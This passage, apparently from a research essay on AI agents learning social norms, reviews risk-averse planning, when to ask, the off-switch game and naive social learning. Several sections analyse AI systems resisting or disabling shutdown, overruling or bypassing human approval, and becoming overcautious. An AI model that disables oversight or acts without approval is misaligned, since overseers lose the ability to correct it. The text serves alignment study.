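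Sampling works badly for obligations that take time to meet. In one experiment, agents drew new norms every 10 steps, but a cleaner had 20 steps to clean the river. If the next draw left out the obligation, an agent already on its way to the river went back to collecting rewards. Keeping a sampled obligation until the agent has met it would probably fix this.

Cranefield and colleagues' agent ranks the candidate norms and follows a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, 18 in the comparison with older methods, even if each is less likely than there being no norm. They call this conservative and accept that the agent may avoid permitted actions. Whether it crosses the courtyard depends on how many other candidates score higher, not on the 0.1 or the 20. Even in a place with no norms, it would follow 18 candidates. They also mention following only the norms that are more likely than no norm,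 but the result would then depend on the prior odds. That agent would cross the courtyard, because the norm against crossing has a probability of 0.1.

The next table adds a reverse case, in which a norm almost certainly exists but counts for little.

| Rule | Gain 1, norm probability 0.1, violation cost 20 | Gain 3, norm probability 0.96, violation cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the expected violation cost | Complies | Acts |
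| Comply if the probability is at least 0.95 | Acts | Complies |
| Follow a sampled set of norms | Acts in 90% of draws | Acts in 4% of draws |
| Follow the top-ranked norms | Depends on the ranking | Depends on the ranking |

The expected-cost rule does best in both cases because it is the only one that uses the costs. It also depends most on estimating small probabilities accurately. If the courtyard norm's true probability were 0.04, crossing would be the better choice, and few learners can reliably tell 0.04 from 0.1.

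### Planning for bad cases

Planning for the average outcome gives no extra weight to bad ones, so some researchers plan for the less favourable part of the posterior. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain no lava, so she forgets to penalise it. The robot treats her reward function as evidence about what she wants, not as a complete statement of it. Any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so the robot can't infer from her function how bad lava is. Similarly, a newcomer who learned all of a group's norms indoors wouldn't know which norms apply in its courtyard.

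The robot draws a sample of possible reward weights from its posterior and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them:

best path = argmax over paths ξ of [ min over sampled weights *w* of *w* · φ(ξ) ]

Here φ(ξ) lists the path's features, such as how much grass it crosses. The robot can look for the worst weights once for the whole path or separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more cautious because it can use a different set of weights for each square. It also worked better, probably because each sample had to assign a low reward to only one kind of terrain, whereas the whole-path version needs a single sample that does so for every kind.

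On new maps that were 5% lava, the cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took Alice's function literally. The cautious robot did well when it could detect each type of terrain, and about as well with only raw measurements of each square. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three familiar types, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

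Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user choose how pessimistic to be. Their method maximises

λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk)

Conditional value at risk is the average return over the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of the posterior. At λ = 1 the agent considers only the overall average, and at λ = 0 only the worst cases. For the tenant with the newspapers, the average return is 1 overall and −17 over the worst 10% of cases, so throwing them out scores above zero only if λ is more than about 0.94, which leaves less than about 6% of the weight for the worst cases.

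In one experiment, an agent ran a factory whose machines might become very expensive if it neglected them. With λ = 1 it never replaced parts, because neglect was cheaper on average. As λ fell it replaced parts more often, and at λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines. Brown and colleagues found that giving up a little expected return could greatly improve the worst cases.

In another experiment, closer to norm learning, the agent saw one demonstration in a grid of white and red squares, in which the demonstrator kept to the white ones. The agent then had to plan from a corner that the demonstration hadn't covered, where the shortest way out crossed red. When it maximised average reward, it went through the red squares. When it tried to avoid doing much worse than the demonstrator, a low λ made it avoid red completely. But when it tried to avoid low reward in absolute terms,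 even λ = 0 sent it through one red square, because white squares might have negative reward too and the detour used more of them. A designer therefore has to choose how to define a bad outcome as well as how strongly the agent should avoid it.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the method to continuous movement and environments whose workings the agent doesn't know. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied a risk measure to the posterior at every step, as though the unknown quantity were redrawn at random each time. A norm that holds at one step usually holds at the next, so a norm learner might do better to judge whole plans.

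Results in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggest that risk-averse planning doesn't always achieve much. On 100 small grids, researchers compared policies that maximised average return with policies that maximised the average of the worst 10% of cases. They computed the posterior by slow, accurate sampling and by the paper's faster approximation. The scores below are judged against the accurate posterior, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100 under the true reward. (Scores under the posterior can exceed 100.)

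| Posterior used for planning | Aim | Average under the posterior | Worst 10% | Under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Best average | 112.1 | 59.9 | 75.4 |
| Accurate | Best worst cases | 107.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| Approximate | Best average | 106.4 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| Approximate | Best worst cases | 89.6 | 49.7 | 66.9 |

With the approximate posterior, caution reduced the average by about 17 points and improved the worst cases by less than 1 point. Both improvements in the worst cases are smaller than their standard errors. The paper attributes the weaker result to the approximate posterior representing the extremes less accurately. A norm learner with rough estimates of improbable norms would probably have the same difficulty.

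Caution has produced clearer benefits in language-model agents, though in a setting where they are uncertain about hidden facts rather than norms. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 1,295 tasks around harmless requests. In about 12% of runs the request conceals a hazard, and acting without checking is then likely to cause irreversible damage. Every check slightly reduces the reward. They trained three small open models either to maximise average reward or with a method that gives much more weight to the worst attempts. The table shows how often each model caused harm when the hazard was present.

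| Model | Before training | Trained on average reward | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% |

The risk-averse models still completed 94% to 99% of the tasks without a hazard, so they became safer mainly by checking more rather than by refusing to act. But they still caused harm in most hazardous runs. Multiplying the penalty for harm by eight helped the average-reward models only a little, because the training method rescales rewards within each group of attempts, which cancels most of the increase. This problem comes from one way of training on averages, and an agent that calculated expected losses directly would respond to a larger penalty.

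### How caution can stop an agent from acting

A learner that believes many false norms, as Oldenburg and Tan's did, will give up many harmless acts. One of that learner's false norms banned moving when the river was very dirty, which made no difference while the river stayed clean. But if the river did become that dirty and the group needed it cleaned, the ban would stop a cleaner who was two steps away. Each forbidden move subtracts as much as meeting the obligation to clean adds, so the cleaner would lose more by walking there than it would gain by cleaning.

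Subtracting expected costs can also make an agent too cautious when the list of candidates is long. Suppose an agent enters the orchard with every candidate at its prior of 0.05 and finds a lone apple on someone else's land. About 20 of the 68 candidates forbid taking it, and most of these differ only in the number of neighbouring apples. With a violation cost of 1 each, they subtract about 1 in total, which is the whole value of the apple. Four candidates forbid moving while facing north, south, east or west, so each step breaks one of them and subtracts another 0.05, five times the ordinary effort of a step. An agent that ignored candidates with a probability below 0.95 would eat the apple. A better remedy than this threshold is a prior that makes variants share the probability of a single norm and gives silly rules very little probability.

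Rules that consider only the worst case are much more restrictive because they ignore how unlikely that case is. The table uses the courtyard example again, but with a lower probability that the norm holds. Crossing gains 1, violating the norm loses 20, and staying out is always worth 0.

| Probability of the norm | Expected value of crossing | Average of the worst 10% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
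| 0.1 | −1 | −19 | −19 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | −1 | −19 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.8 | −19 |

A worst-case agent will cross only if the evidence rules the norm out completely. In the orchard, some candidate forbids every possible move, so the agent would never leave its starting square. Brown and colleagues give the similar example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

In practice, an agent like Alice's robot considers only the worst case in its sample, so its caution depends on the sample's size. A norm with probability 0.01 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 and a 63% chance in a sample of 100. Giving the agent more computing time to draw a larger sample would therefore make it more cautious, even if the evidence and the stakes stayed the same.

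Worst-case rules also need a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if an agent scores one option as zero under every hypothesis, it will choose that option unless another is better under all of them. If the zero is the agent's starting position, it will tend to stay there when it is very unsure. They got better results by setting the zero at the average behaviour on the training maps, so that an unsure agent falls back on what it did there. A newcomer's equivalent might be to do what most people nearby are doing. Standing still is a poor default where there are obligations to act, such as returning a tray after a meal.

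Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as readily as unfamiliar bad ones. Learners find it hard to notice when they are being too cautious. Someone may tell the traveller off for wrongly crossing the courtyard, but nobody has any reason to comment if they needlessly walk around it every day.

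## When to ask and when to accept correction

The traveller who wants to cross the courtyard can also ask someone who knows. Crossing gains 1, breaking a norm would lose 20, and the traveller gives the norm a probability of 0.1. Suppose asking takes time and effort worth 0.5. If the answer is always right, the traveller crosses in the nine cases out of ten where there is no norm, so asking is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4.

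In general, let *g* be the gain, *C* the violation cost, *k* the price of asking and *p* the probability of the norm.

| Option | Expected value | In the courtyard |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 0 |
| Act | *g* − *pC* | −1 |
| Ask | (1 − *p*)*g* − *k* | 0.4 |

Comparing the last row with the other two shows that asking is best when

*k*/(*C* − *g*) < *p* < 1 − *k*/*g*

In the courtyard, this range runs from 0.5/19, or about 2.6%, to 50%. Below it, the traveller is sure enough to cross without asking, and above it, the question isn't worth asking because the answer will probably be no.

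Asking is worth more when the answer can be used many times. If the traveller will pass the courtyard on ten days, asking once is worth 10 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 8.5, compared with 7.1 for crossing on the first day and seeing whether anyone objects. The upper limit of the range then rises from 50% to 95%.

A traveller who kept only the best guess or the mean penalty would never ask, because no answer would seem able to change what they do.

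Answers can also be wrong. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, and the traveller does as they say, asking is worth

0.9(1 − *e*) − 1.9*e* − 0.5 = 0.4 − 2.8*e*

The 1.9 is the 0.1 probability of a norm times the net loss of 19 from breaking it. Asking stops being worthwhile when *e* exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. Mistaken permission does more damage than mistaken refusal, so asking would be worthwhile up to an error rate of 21% if the person's only errors were to allow what the norm forbids, and up to 44% if their only errors were to forbid what is allowed.

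To test whether an agent asks at the right times, a researcher could vary the burden of asking and the probability of the norm, and see whether the agent starts and stops asking near these limits. The experiments by Dong and colleagues, which tested whether models check for hidden hazards, are fairly similar to this test. An agent may fail to check because it misjudges the probability or because it doesn't act on a correct estimate, so a good test would also record the agent's stated probabilities.

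### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that can let a person stop it before it acts. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but doesn't know how much she values a proposed act. If that value is *U*, the robot can:

- act immediately, which is worth *U*
- propose the act and wait, which is worth *U* if she allows it and 0 if she switches the robot off
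- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A person who knows what she wants and always chooses rationally will stop exactly those acts whose value is below zero. By waiting, the robot keeps all the good outcomes and avoids all the bad ones. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if *U* might be positive or negative, even if the robot is almost sure that the act is good. In the courtyard, this corresponds to *k* = 0 and answers that are never wrong, so asking is best at every probability between 0 and 1.

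The result weakens when the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. They model human error as noisily rational choice, so serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones. The next table applies this model to the courtyard, with a consistency β of 1 and no penalty for waiting.

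| Probability of the norm | Act | Wait for a faultless person | Wait for a noisily rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.73 |

The noisily rational person almost never allows a forbidden crossing, but she refuses a permitted one 27% of the time. The protection she provides is worth those needless refusals when the norm has a probability of 0.1, but not when it has a probability of 0.01.

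Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derived the exact threshold for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In terms of the consistency β, waiting is best if and only if

|μ| ≤ βσ²/2

Suppose β is 1 and the robot expects the act to be worth 1. It should wait if σ is 2, because the threshold is then 2. If learning reduces σ to 1, the threshold falls to 0.5 and the robot should act. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

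These results strongly support keeping a distribution. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, proved that if the person is only boundedly rational, a robot that is certain of her preferences will disable its off switch. In their model, uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer.

A designer can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait but worse at choosing an act to propose, and this loss grows with the number of possible acts.

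### What blind obedience gives up

A robot that always obeys can't do better than the orders it receives. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) considered a person who gives an order at every step and a robot that may follow it or do something else. The robot treats each order as noisy evidence of what the person wants. They proved that a robot that acts on the posterior mean does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. The robot can combine many past orders, so one bad order has little influence.

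The robot also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows an order only when the order is the best choice. That is desirable if its model is right, but in Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience and still did better than a blindly obedient one. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore err towards including too many.

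A point estimate has an advantage over the posterior in deciding when to obey. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot using the maximum likelihood estimate, the preferences that make the orders most probable, obeys the person's first order whenever a robot using the posterior mean would. Its behaviour also stays the same if it misjudges how consistent she is, because that error multiplies all its estimated weights by the same factor. But the guarantee covers only the first order. The cases in which the posterior mean does worse use specially chosen priors, so they are a reason to choose the prior carefully but only weak evidence against keeping a posterior.

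Milli and colleagues also propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys for an initial period, checks whether its model can explain the orders, and keeps obeying if the model can't. With ten initial orders, this improved the results of robots that lacked important features and did not worsen the results of the others.

### Learners with the wrong model or prior

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that an off switch is most needed when the robot's program contains an error, which is also when the robot may have no reason to respect it. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a safe act is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50. The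 faulty robot then prefers the risky act whatever the person wants, so none of her orders can change its decision. The bad outcome therefore occurs in 5% of runs and lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the person could gain from the other runs.

Carey's remedy is to make the robot stop when told to, whatever it infers. That raises the average to 0.9 if the human orders the safe act and then a shutdown. However, the robot may avoid the places where the switch works if it can. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, and a robot with no incentive to remove it.

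Milli and colleagues' safeguard may miss such errors. If a robot's model treats a good act and a bad one as the same act, and the robot always performs the bad one, it will predict the person's orders perfectly and pass the check. Carey's examples show that these failures are possible, not how common they are, but they make a good case for at least one rule that doesn't depend on the inference. For a newcomer, that rule could be "stop whenever anyone objects", since stopping loses little in a courtyard.

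A bad prior can have the same effect as a programming error. Suppose the traveller gives the norm a probability of only 0.001 and thinks that people who object are wrong 10% of the time. After one objection, the probability rises to about 0.009, so crossing still seems worth 0.82. A second, independent objection raises it to 0.075, which is enough to stop them.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that even a little human error can make it better for an assistant to act without asking. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, while letting her decide is worth 40.5 if her answers are reliable. If her answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking. This limit is much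 lower than the 14% in the courtyard example because booking the worst hotel loses only 10, whereas breaking the norm loses 20.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. An assistant that defers must do what Alice says, while one that listens can still book after she refuses. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40 and listening is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would ignore her answer. Free information never makes an expected-value maximiser worse off, provided it is certain to update by Bayes' rule, but this is only a reason to hear Alice's answer, not to defer to it. Agents that give extra weight to bad cases may even choose not to hear it, since it might mislead them, so the cautious planners described earlier won't necessarily ask more.

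One reply is that the assistant is right to overrule unreliable answers, and Neth accepts this if the prior is reasonable. But people hoped deference would protect them from a badly chosen objective, and a badly chosen prior may be just as hard to avoid.

### When the learner has nothing left to learn

A learner that defers because it is uncertain loses that reason once it resolves its uncertainty. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes how an AI can have a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain. Suppose an AI is unsure which of three goals is right, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and infers that its current goal is wrong. Shutting down may then seem better than pursuing a compromise between the other two. But if the AI foresees that it could study the programmers until it knows the right goal, and then pursue that goal itself, it can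 have a reason to avoid the shutdown.

Making the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal doesn't keep it deferring to people. It defers because it thinks their behaviour reflects what they want, but that implies it can learn the right goal from their behaviour, which contradicts the belief that it can't.

Arbital accepts that an AI would not need correction if its initial beliefs reliably led it to learn what people want, but nobody knows how to write such beliefs. The argument is therefore mostly about misspecified priors. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over the argument between two research groups. It gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour.

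Norms change, which gives a norm learner another reason to keep asking. Suppose the traveller is certain that there is no courtyard norm today, but thinks there is a 1% chance each month that one will appear. After three months away, they would put the probability at about 3%, which is high enough to ask again, whereas a learner that treated norms as fixed would never ask again.

### When the person asked sees less

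The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant can run code to delete a person's files. Only the person knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely.

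| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, she does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, and they earn 1 on average. They earn 7/4 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, because she then learns from a request for approval that the code is new. So it can be best for an assistant to bypass even a perfectly rational person who wants the same outcome.

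Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, once the person could see the full version number, an assistant that had always waited began to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send her a limited message can also make it defer less. But if it can tell her everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best policies.

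Garber and colleagues argue that this disobedience may be harmful even though it gives the person a higher payoff, because that payoff may leave out things she cares about. They leave open how often such examples arise in practice, and consider only a single round with free feedback. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an uncertain learner won't carry on when an attentive person would stop it. These include that the learner knows what the person observes and that the person doesn't ask for needless shutdowns.

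A newcomer can get a more useful answer by including the relevant facts in the question. "May I cross?" may get a different answer from "May I cross with this muddy bicycle?"

### When the authority is a group

In the off-switch game, the person with the switch is also the person whose wishes count. No single member of a group has that position. A resident who says "I don't mind" reports only their own attitude, which doesn't settle whether the group has a norm. "Would people here object?" is therefore a better question than "Do you mind?", although the answer is still only evidence about the norm.

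Asking several people can help. Suppose each resident is wrong 20% of the time, but each question lowers the payoff by only 0.05. Asking one resident is worth 0.29, and following the majority of three is worth 0.46. If all three learned the rule from the same guidebook and repeat the same mistakes, asking all three is worth only 0.19.

If one equally reliable resident says yes and another says no, the answers cancel out and the traveller is back at a probability of 0.1. The traveller should then go round unless another question is worth asking. But if the residents belong to subgroups with different norms, the traveller would do better to find out who uses the courtyard and ask them.

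Newcomers who would each defer when alone may also stop deferring in a group. In Agrawal and colleagues' example, two software agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can approve or stop both. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's. Each would wait for approval if the other campaign were off, but together they both launch without approval, because each agent that waits might see the manager run only the other's campaign. Both agents would wait if the value of running both campaigns were the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues leave cases with several human authorities to future work.

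A group's correction also tends to come after an act has done harm, whereas the off switch stops the act beforehand. Suppose the traveller crosses every day for ten days unless someone objects, and each violation lowers the plan's value by 20 because it harms others, whether or not anyone objects. If somebody is certain to object, the plan is worth 7.1, as before. If people object to only one violation in five, a traveller who breaks a real norm will do so about 4.5 times on average, and the plan is worth about 0.5. Asking first is still worth 8.5, so it is much better than waiting for correction when people rarely object.

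### Sanctions as evidence or as a cost

An agent can treat a sanction as evidence about what is permitted, or only as something unpleasant to avoid. Suppose an agent of the second kind is scolded for crossing a courtyard. Crossing is worth 1 to the agent, and a scolding subtracts 5. Residents notice half of all crossings by day and one in ten at night. Crossing by day is worth 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5, so the agent stops doing it. But crossing at night is worth 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the agent crosses then instead.

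The other agent started with a probability of 0.1 that the norm exists, and thinks a scolding is 20 times as likely if it does. The scolding raises the probability to 0.69, so the agent now subtracts 0.69 × 20, or about 14, from the value of crossing, even in the dark. This agent also has a reason to be seen when it is unsure, because others can only correct violations they notice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same distinction between a person's decision to switch a robot off and a lightning strike. Suppose something lets an act proceed with probability *q*, regardless of whether the act is good. Waiting is then worth *qU*, which is never more than the larger of *U* and 0. A robot that sees being switched off as this kind of accident gains nothing by leaving the switch alone. If it expects its act to be good, it has a reason to disable the switch.

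A designer who uses sanctions only as negative reward doesn't need a list of possible norms or a theory of why people object. But the designer must assume that sanctions are frequent and severe enough wherever the agent goes, and that the agent can't do much to avoid notice. The second assumption becomes less safe as the agent becomes more capable. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, reward-maximising programs exploited a similar loophole by collecting praise without finishing the task.

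To learn from sanctions, an agent needs the true norm among its hypotheses and a reasonable idea of how often people object by mistake or out of malice. It must also care about complying when nobody is watching. Otherwise, it could infer the norm perfectly and use that knowledge only to predict which violations would be sanctioned.

A designer could combine the two, so that an aversion to scolding restrains an agent whose inference is wrong. The combined agent would still prefer not to be noticed, but at a norm probability of 0.69 it would gain only 5 by avoiding the scolding, too little to make crossing at night worthwhile.

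## Groups in which everyone is learning the norms

A newcomer usually joins people who already know the norms. But a new office, an online forum or a team of software agents may consist mostly of newcomers, all trying to learn the norms by watching one another. Each member's behaviour then depends on what they have inferred from the others.

Ideally, a learner in such a group would work out what every member believes about the norms, what every member thinks the others believe, and so on, but this quickly becomes too much to compute. Oldenburg and Tan avoid the problem by having each agent assume that a shared set of norms exists and that all the others already know it for certain. An agent can then treat others' behaviour as direct evidence about the norms, without working out what they believe. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that this strong assumption may be false, since the others may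 be just as unsure and acting on guesses.

### Normative equilibrium

In Oldenburg and Tan's theory, a group is in a normative equilibrium when no agent expects to do better by changing its own behaviour, each agent expects to comply nearly all the time with the norms it thinks may hold, and all the agents have the same beliefs about which norms those are. If the first two conditions hold but the agents' beliefs differ, the equilibrium is only subjective. For example, one diner might always return their tray and another always leave it, each seeing no reason to change given what they believe the rules are.

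The shared beliefs can be uncertain, but a particular set of norms is stable once the beliefs concentrate on it. The definition doesn't require the norms to be useful, so a group could satisfy it if all its members were sure that nobody may move while facing east.

### Passing norms on

The generational experiment had six agents in the orchard, two in each of the three roles. Three of the six began with full knowledge of the norms. Every agent had a fixed lifespan, with starting ages staggered so that they did not all die at once. When one died, a newcomer took over its role, starting with the usual low prior for every candidate norm.

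A ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600, even though a single newcomer among experienced agents had learned most of the norms within 300 steps.

Oldenburg and Tan attribute the difference partly to how much behaviour newcomers could observe. Everyone follows the ban, so a newcomer could learn it from five other agents. A duty to clean the river applies only to cleaners, so a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Agents also redrew their norms every 10 steps, which made them drop duties halfway through and left the next generation with less evidence.

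The assumption that others know the norms probably made this worse. Suppose a cleaner gives the duty a probability of 0.8 and must include it in two draws in a row to finish the job. The cleaner will then finish only 64% of the time. An observer who assumes that the cleaner is certain of the norm will treat the 36% of jobs left unfinished as evidence that the duty does not exist. The observer then attempts the duty less often on its own turn.

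The group may also have lost its most valuable norms, because a norm's survival in this experiment depended on how easy it was to observe rather than how much it helped. In a separate test, agents that practised all five norms collected more reward and kept more of the orchard productive than agents with none. The cleaning duties seem to have contributed most, while bans on picking apples in sparse patches had little effect.

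### Norms that start from nothing

The emergence experiment had three learners, one in each role, and no agents who already knew the norms. The learners drew new norms every 15 steps, for 300 steps. Each of the 68 candidate norms started with a probability of 0.05, so an agent's first draw contained 3.4 norms on average. Each learner therefore began by obeying a few randomly chosen norms, and the other two interpreted this behaviour as compliance by someone who knew the norms.

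The learners converged. Oldenburg and Tan tracked the ordinary average of the three agents' beliefs and the geometric mean, which stays low if even one agent is doubtful. Beliefs of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.68 but a geometric mean of 0.37. The ordinary average rose gradually and the geometric mean rose sharply later, which suggests that some agents became convinced before the others.

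Many of the rules they agreed on had no use. The table shows some of the most common.

| Rule that emerged | Runs out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Do not move when the river is more than 55% dirty | 8 |
| Do not move when the river is more than 60% dirty | 8 |
| "Egalitarian" agents must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty | 8 |
| Do not move while facing east | 6 |
| Do not enter anyone else's land | 4 |

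(The paper prints these frequencies as 0.61%, 0.46% and 0.31%, but with 13 runs they must be 61%, 46% and 31%.)

Oldenburg and Tan blame the violation costs, which gave agents a reason to obey any rule they believed in, even a useless one. This explains why useless rules last, but not why three agents with no evidence became so sure of them. Oldenburg and Tan expect better norms to emerge if agents are more strategic about which rules they follow.

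### Counting each other's guesses

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are the only diners in a cafeteria that has no tray norm, and all three are new there. Each starts with odds of 0.5 (a probability of 1/3) that a norm exists. As in the first cafeteria example, they think nine in ten diners return their trays if there is a norm, and three in ten do so out of tidiness if there isn't. Each returned tray they see therefore multiplies their odds by 3. Skipping the walk to the rack is worth 2 and the violation cost is 5, so they return their own trays once they think the norm's probability exceeds 0.4.

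Ann finishes first and returns her tray because she likes things tidy. Ben's odds rise to 1.5, a probability of 0.6, so he returns his. Cleo has seen two returned trays, which raises her odds to 4.5, so she returns hers too. By the end of the meal, each of them has seen the other two return their trays.

| Meals so far | Odds each diner gives the norm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
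| 1 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 40.5 | 0.976 |
| 3 | 364.5 | 0.997 |

After three meals, Ann's tidiness alone has made all three almost certain of a norm that nobody held. If she had left her tray, Ben's odds would have dropped to 0.07, and the group would probably have come to believe that there was no norm.

Keeping a posterior doesn't help them, because the mistake is in the likelihood. The mistake is also hard to undo. A diner who samples from this posterior will leave a tray about once in 365 meals, and when one does, the others' odds fall only from 364 to 52. If Ben, who now sincerely believes in the norm, then scolds the offender, the earlier factor of 20 for a scolding raises Cleo's odds above 1,000.

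Arguably, the diners are no longer wrong. By the third meal, each expects the others to return their trays, and on an account like Bicchieri's they may be close to having a real norm. Oldenburg and Tan present this kind of bootstrapping as a way for norms to arise without enforcement, and it can be useful where any shared rule is better than none. But here each diner gives up 2 at every meal for nothing. It would be worse if the cafeteria had long-standing members who were away and wanted trays left on the tables.

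### How to avoid overcounting

The diners could allow for each other's uncertainty. If Ben knows that Ann is new too, her returned tray is evidence only of her tidiness. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so his odds stay at 0.5 and he leaves his own tray on the table.

If he can't tell who is new, he can average over the possibilities. Let *k* be the probability that a diner knows the local rule, and *r* the chance that a diner who doesn't know it returns the tray anyway. The likelihood ratio for a returned tray is then

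[0.9*k* + *r*(1 − *k*)] / [0.3*k* + *r*(1 − *k*)]

Suppose *k* is 0.5. Ann's tray has a ratio of 2, because *r* is 0.3 for the first diner. After watching Ann, Ben would return his tray even if he knew nothing, so his *r* is 1 and his tray has a ratio of only about 1.5. Cleo's odds therefore reach about 1.5 instead of 4.5.

A rougher remedy is to discount evidence that isn't independent. Cleo could count Ann's tray and ignore Ben's, since Ben was watching Ann. Exact discounting can require giving someone's choice a negative weight, which economists call anti-imitation. If Ben and a fourth diner both relied partly on Ann's choice, a person who adds up all three choices counts Ann's evidence three times, and has to weight Ann's own choice negatively to correct for this. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) describes earlier experiments in which people showed little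 anti-imitation. Many participants responded sensibly when everyone could see all the earlier choices, but on a more complex network, a model of naive learners fitted their choices better.

Exchanging probabilities is not enough either. *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan, 2018) analyses agents that share both their opinions and their confidence, and that treat one another's opinions as independent when combining them by Bayes' rule. Under mild conditions these agents reach a consensus that depends on how central each agent is in the network as well as on how good its evidence is. Agreement in such a group is therefore weak evidence that the group is right. Ben would help Cleo more by giving his reason, "I'm only going by what Ann did", than by reporting that he is 60% sure.

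Naive learners also do badly when what they are tracking keeps changing, as norms do. In *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), agents that treated their neighbours' actions as private evidence learned substantially worse than rational agents.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) reviews models in which even rational people can keep copying a wrong choice forever. People choose one after another, each seeing what came before, and once the earlier choices outweigh any one person's private evidence, everyone copies them. A wrong choice can persist even if people see how earlier choices turned out. For example, a group that finds an option that reliably gives a reward of 1 may never try another that would have given 2. In the same way, a group that always returns its trays never finds out that nobody would mind if they didn't. Rational copiers do at least know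 that later copying adds no evidence, so their confidence stops growing.

Waiting to see what others do often helps a lone newcomer, but it is less useful when everyone does it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes a model in which everyone waits until the best-informed person acts and the rest then follow at once, so the whole group's behaviour depends on one person's evidence.

### Arbitrary rules as evidence of enforcement

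The useless rules that emerged in the orchard may have a use after all. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, distinguish important rules, where one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, from "silly" rules, where it doesn't. Their example is the Awá of Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine hunting trips and used nine. They use only dark feathers, and they mock the one man who uses bright ones. (Such rules also make good test material: Wynn and colleagues invented some that a language model could not already know from its training.)

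In the model, everyone knows the rules but nobody knows how many members will punish violations. Each interaction involves a potential victim, a bystander and a scofflaw, who complies only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains 1 if the scofflaw complies with an important rule and loses 1 otherwise, but silly rules don't affect the victim's payoff. Members who see too few punishers can leave the group for good, and staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the bystanders punish.

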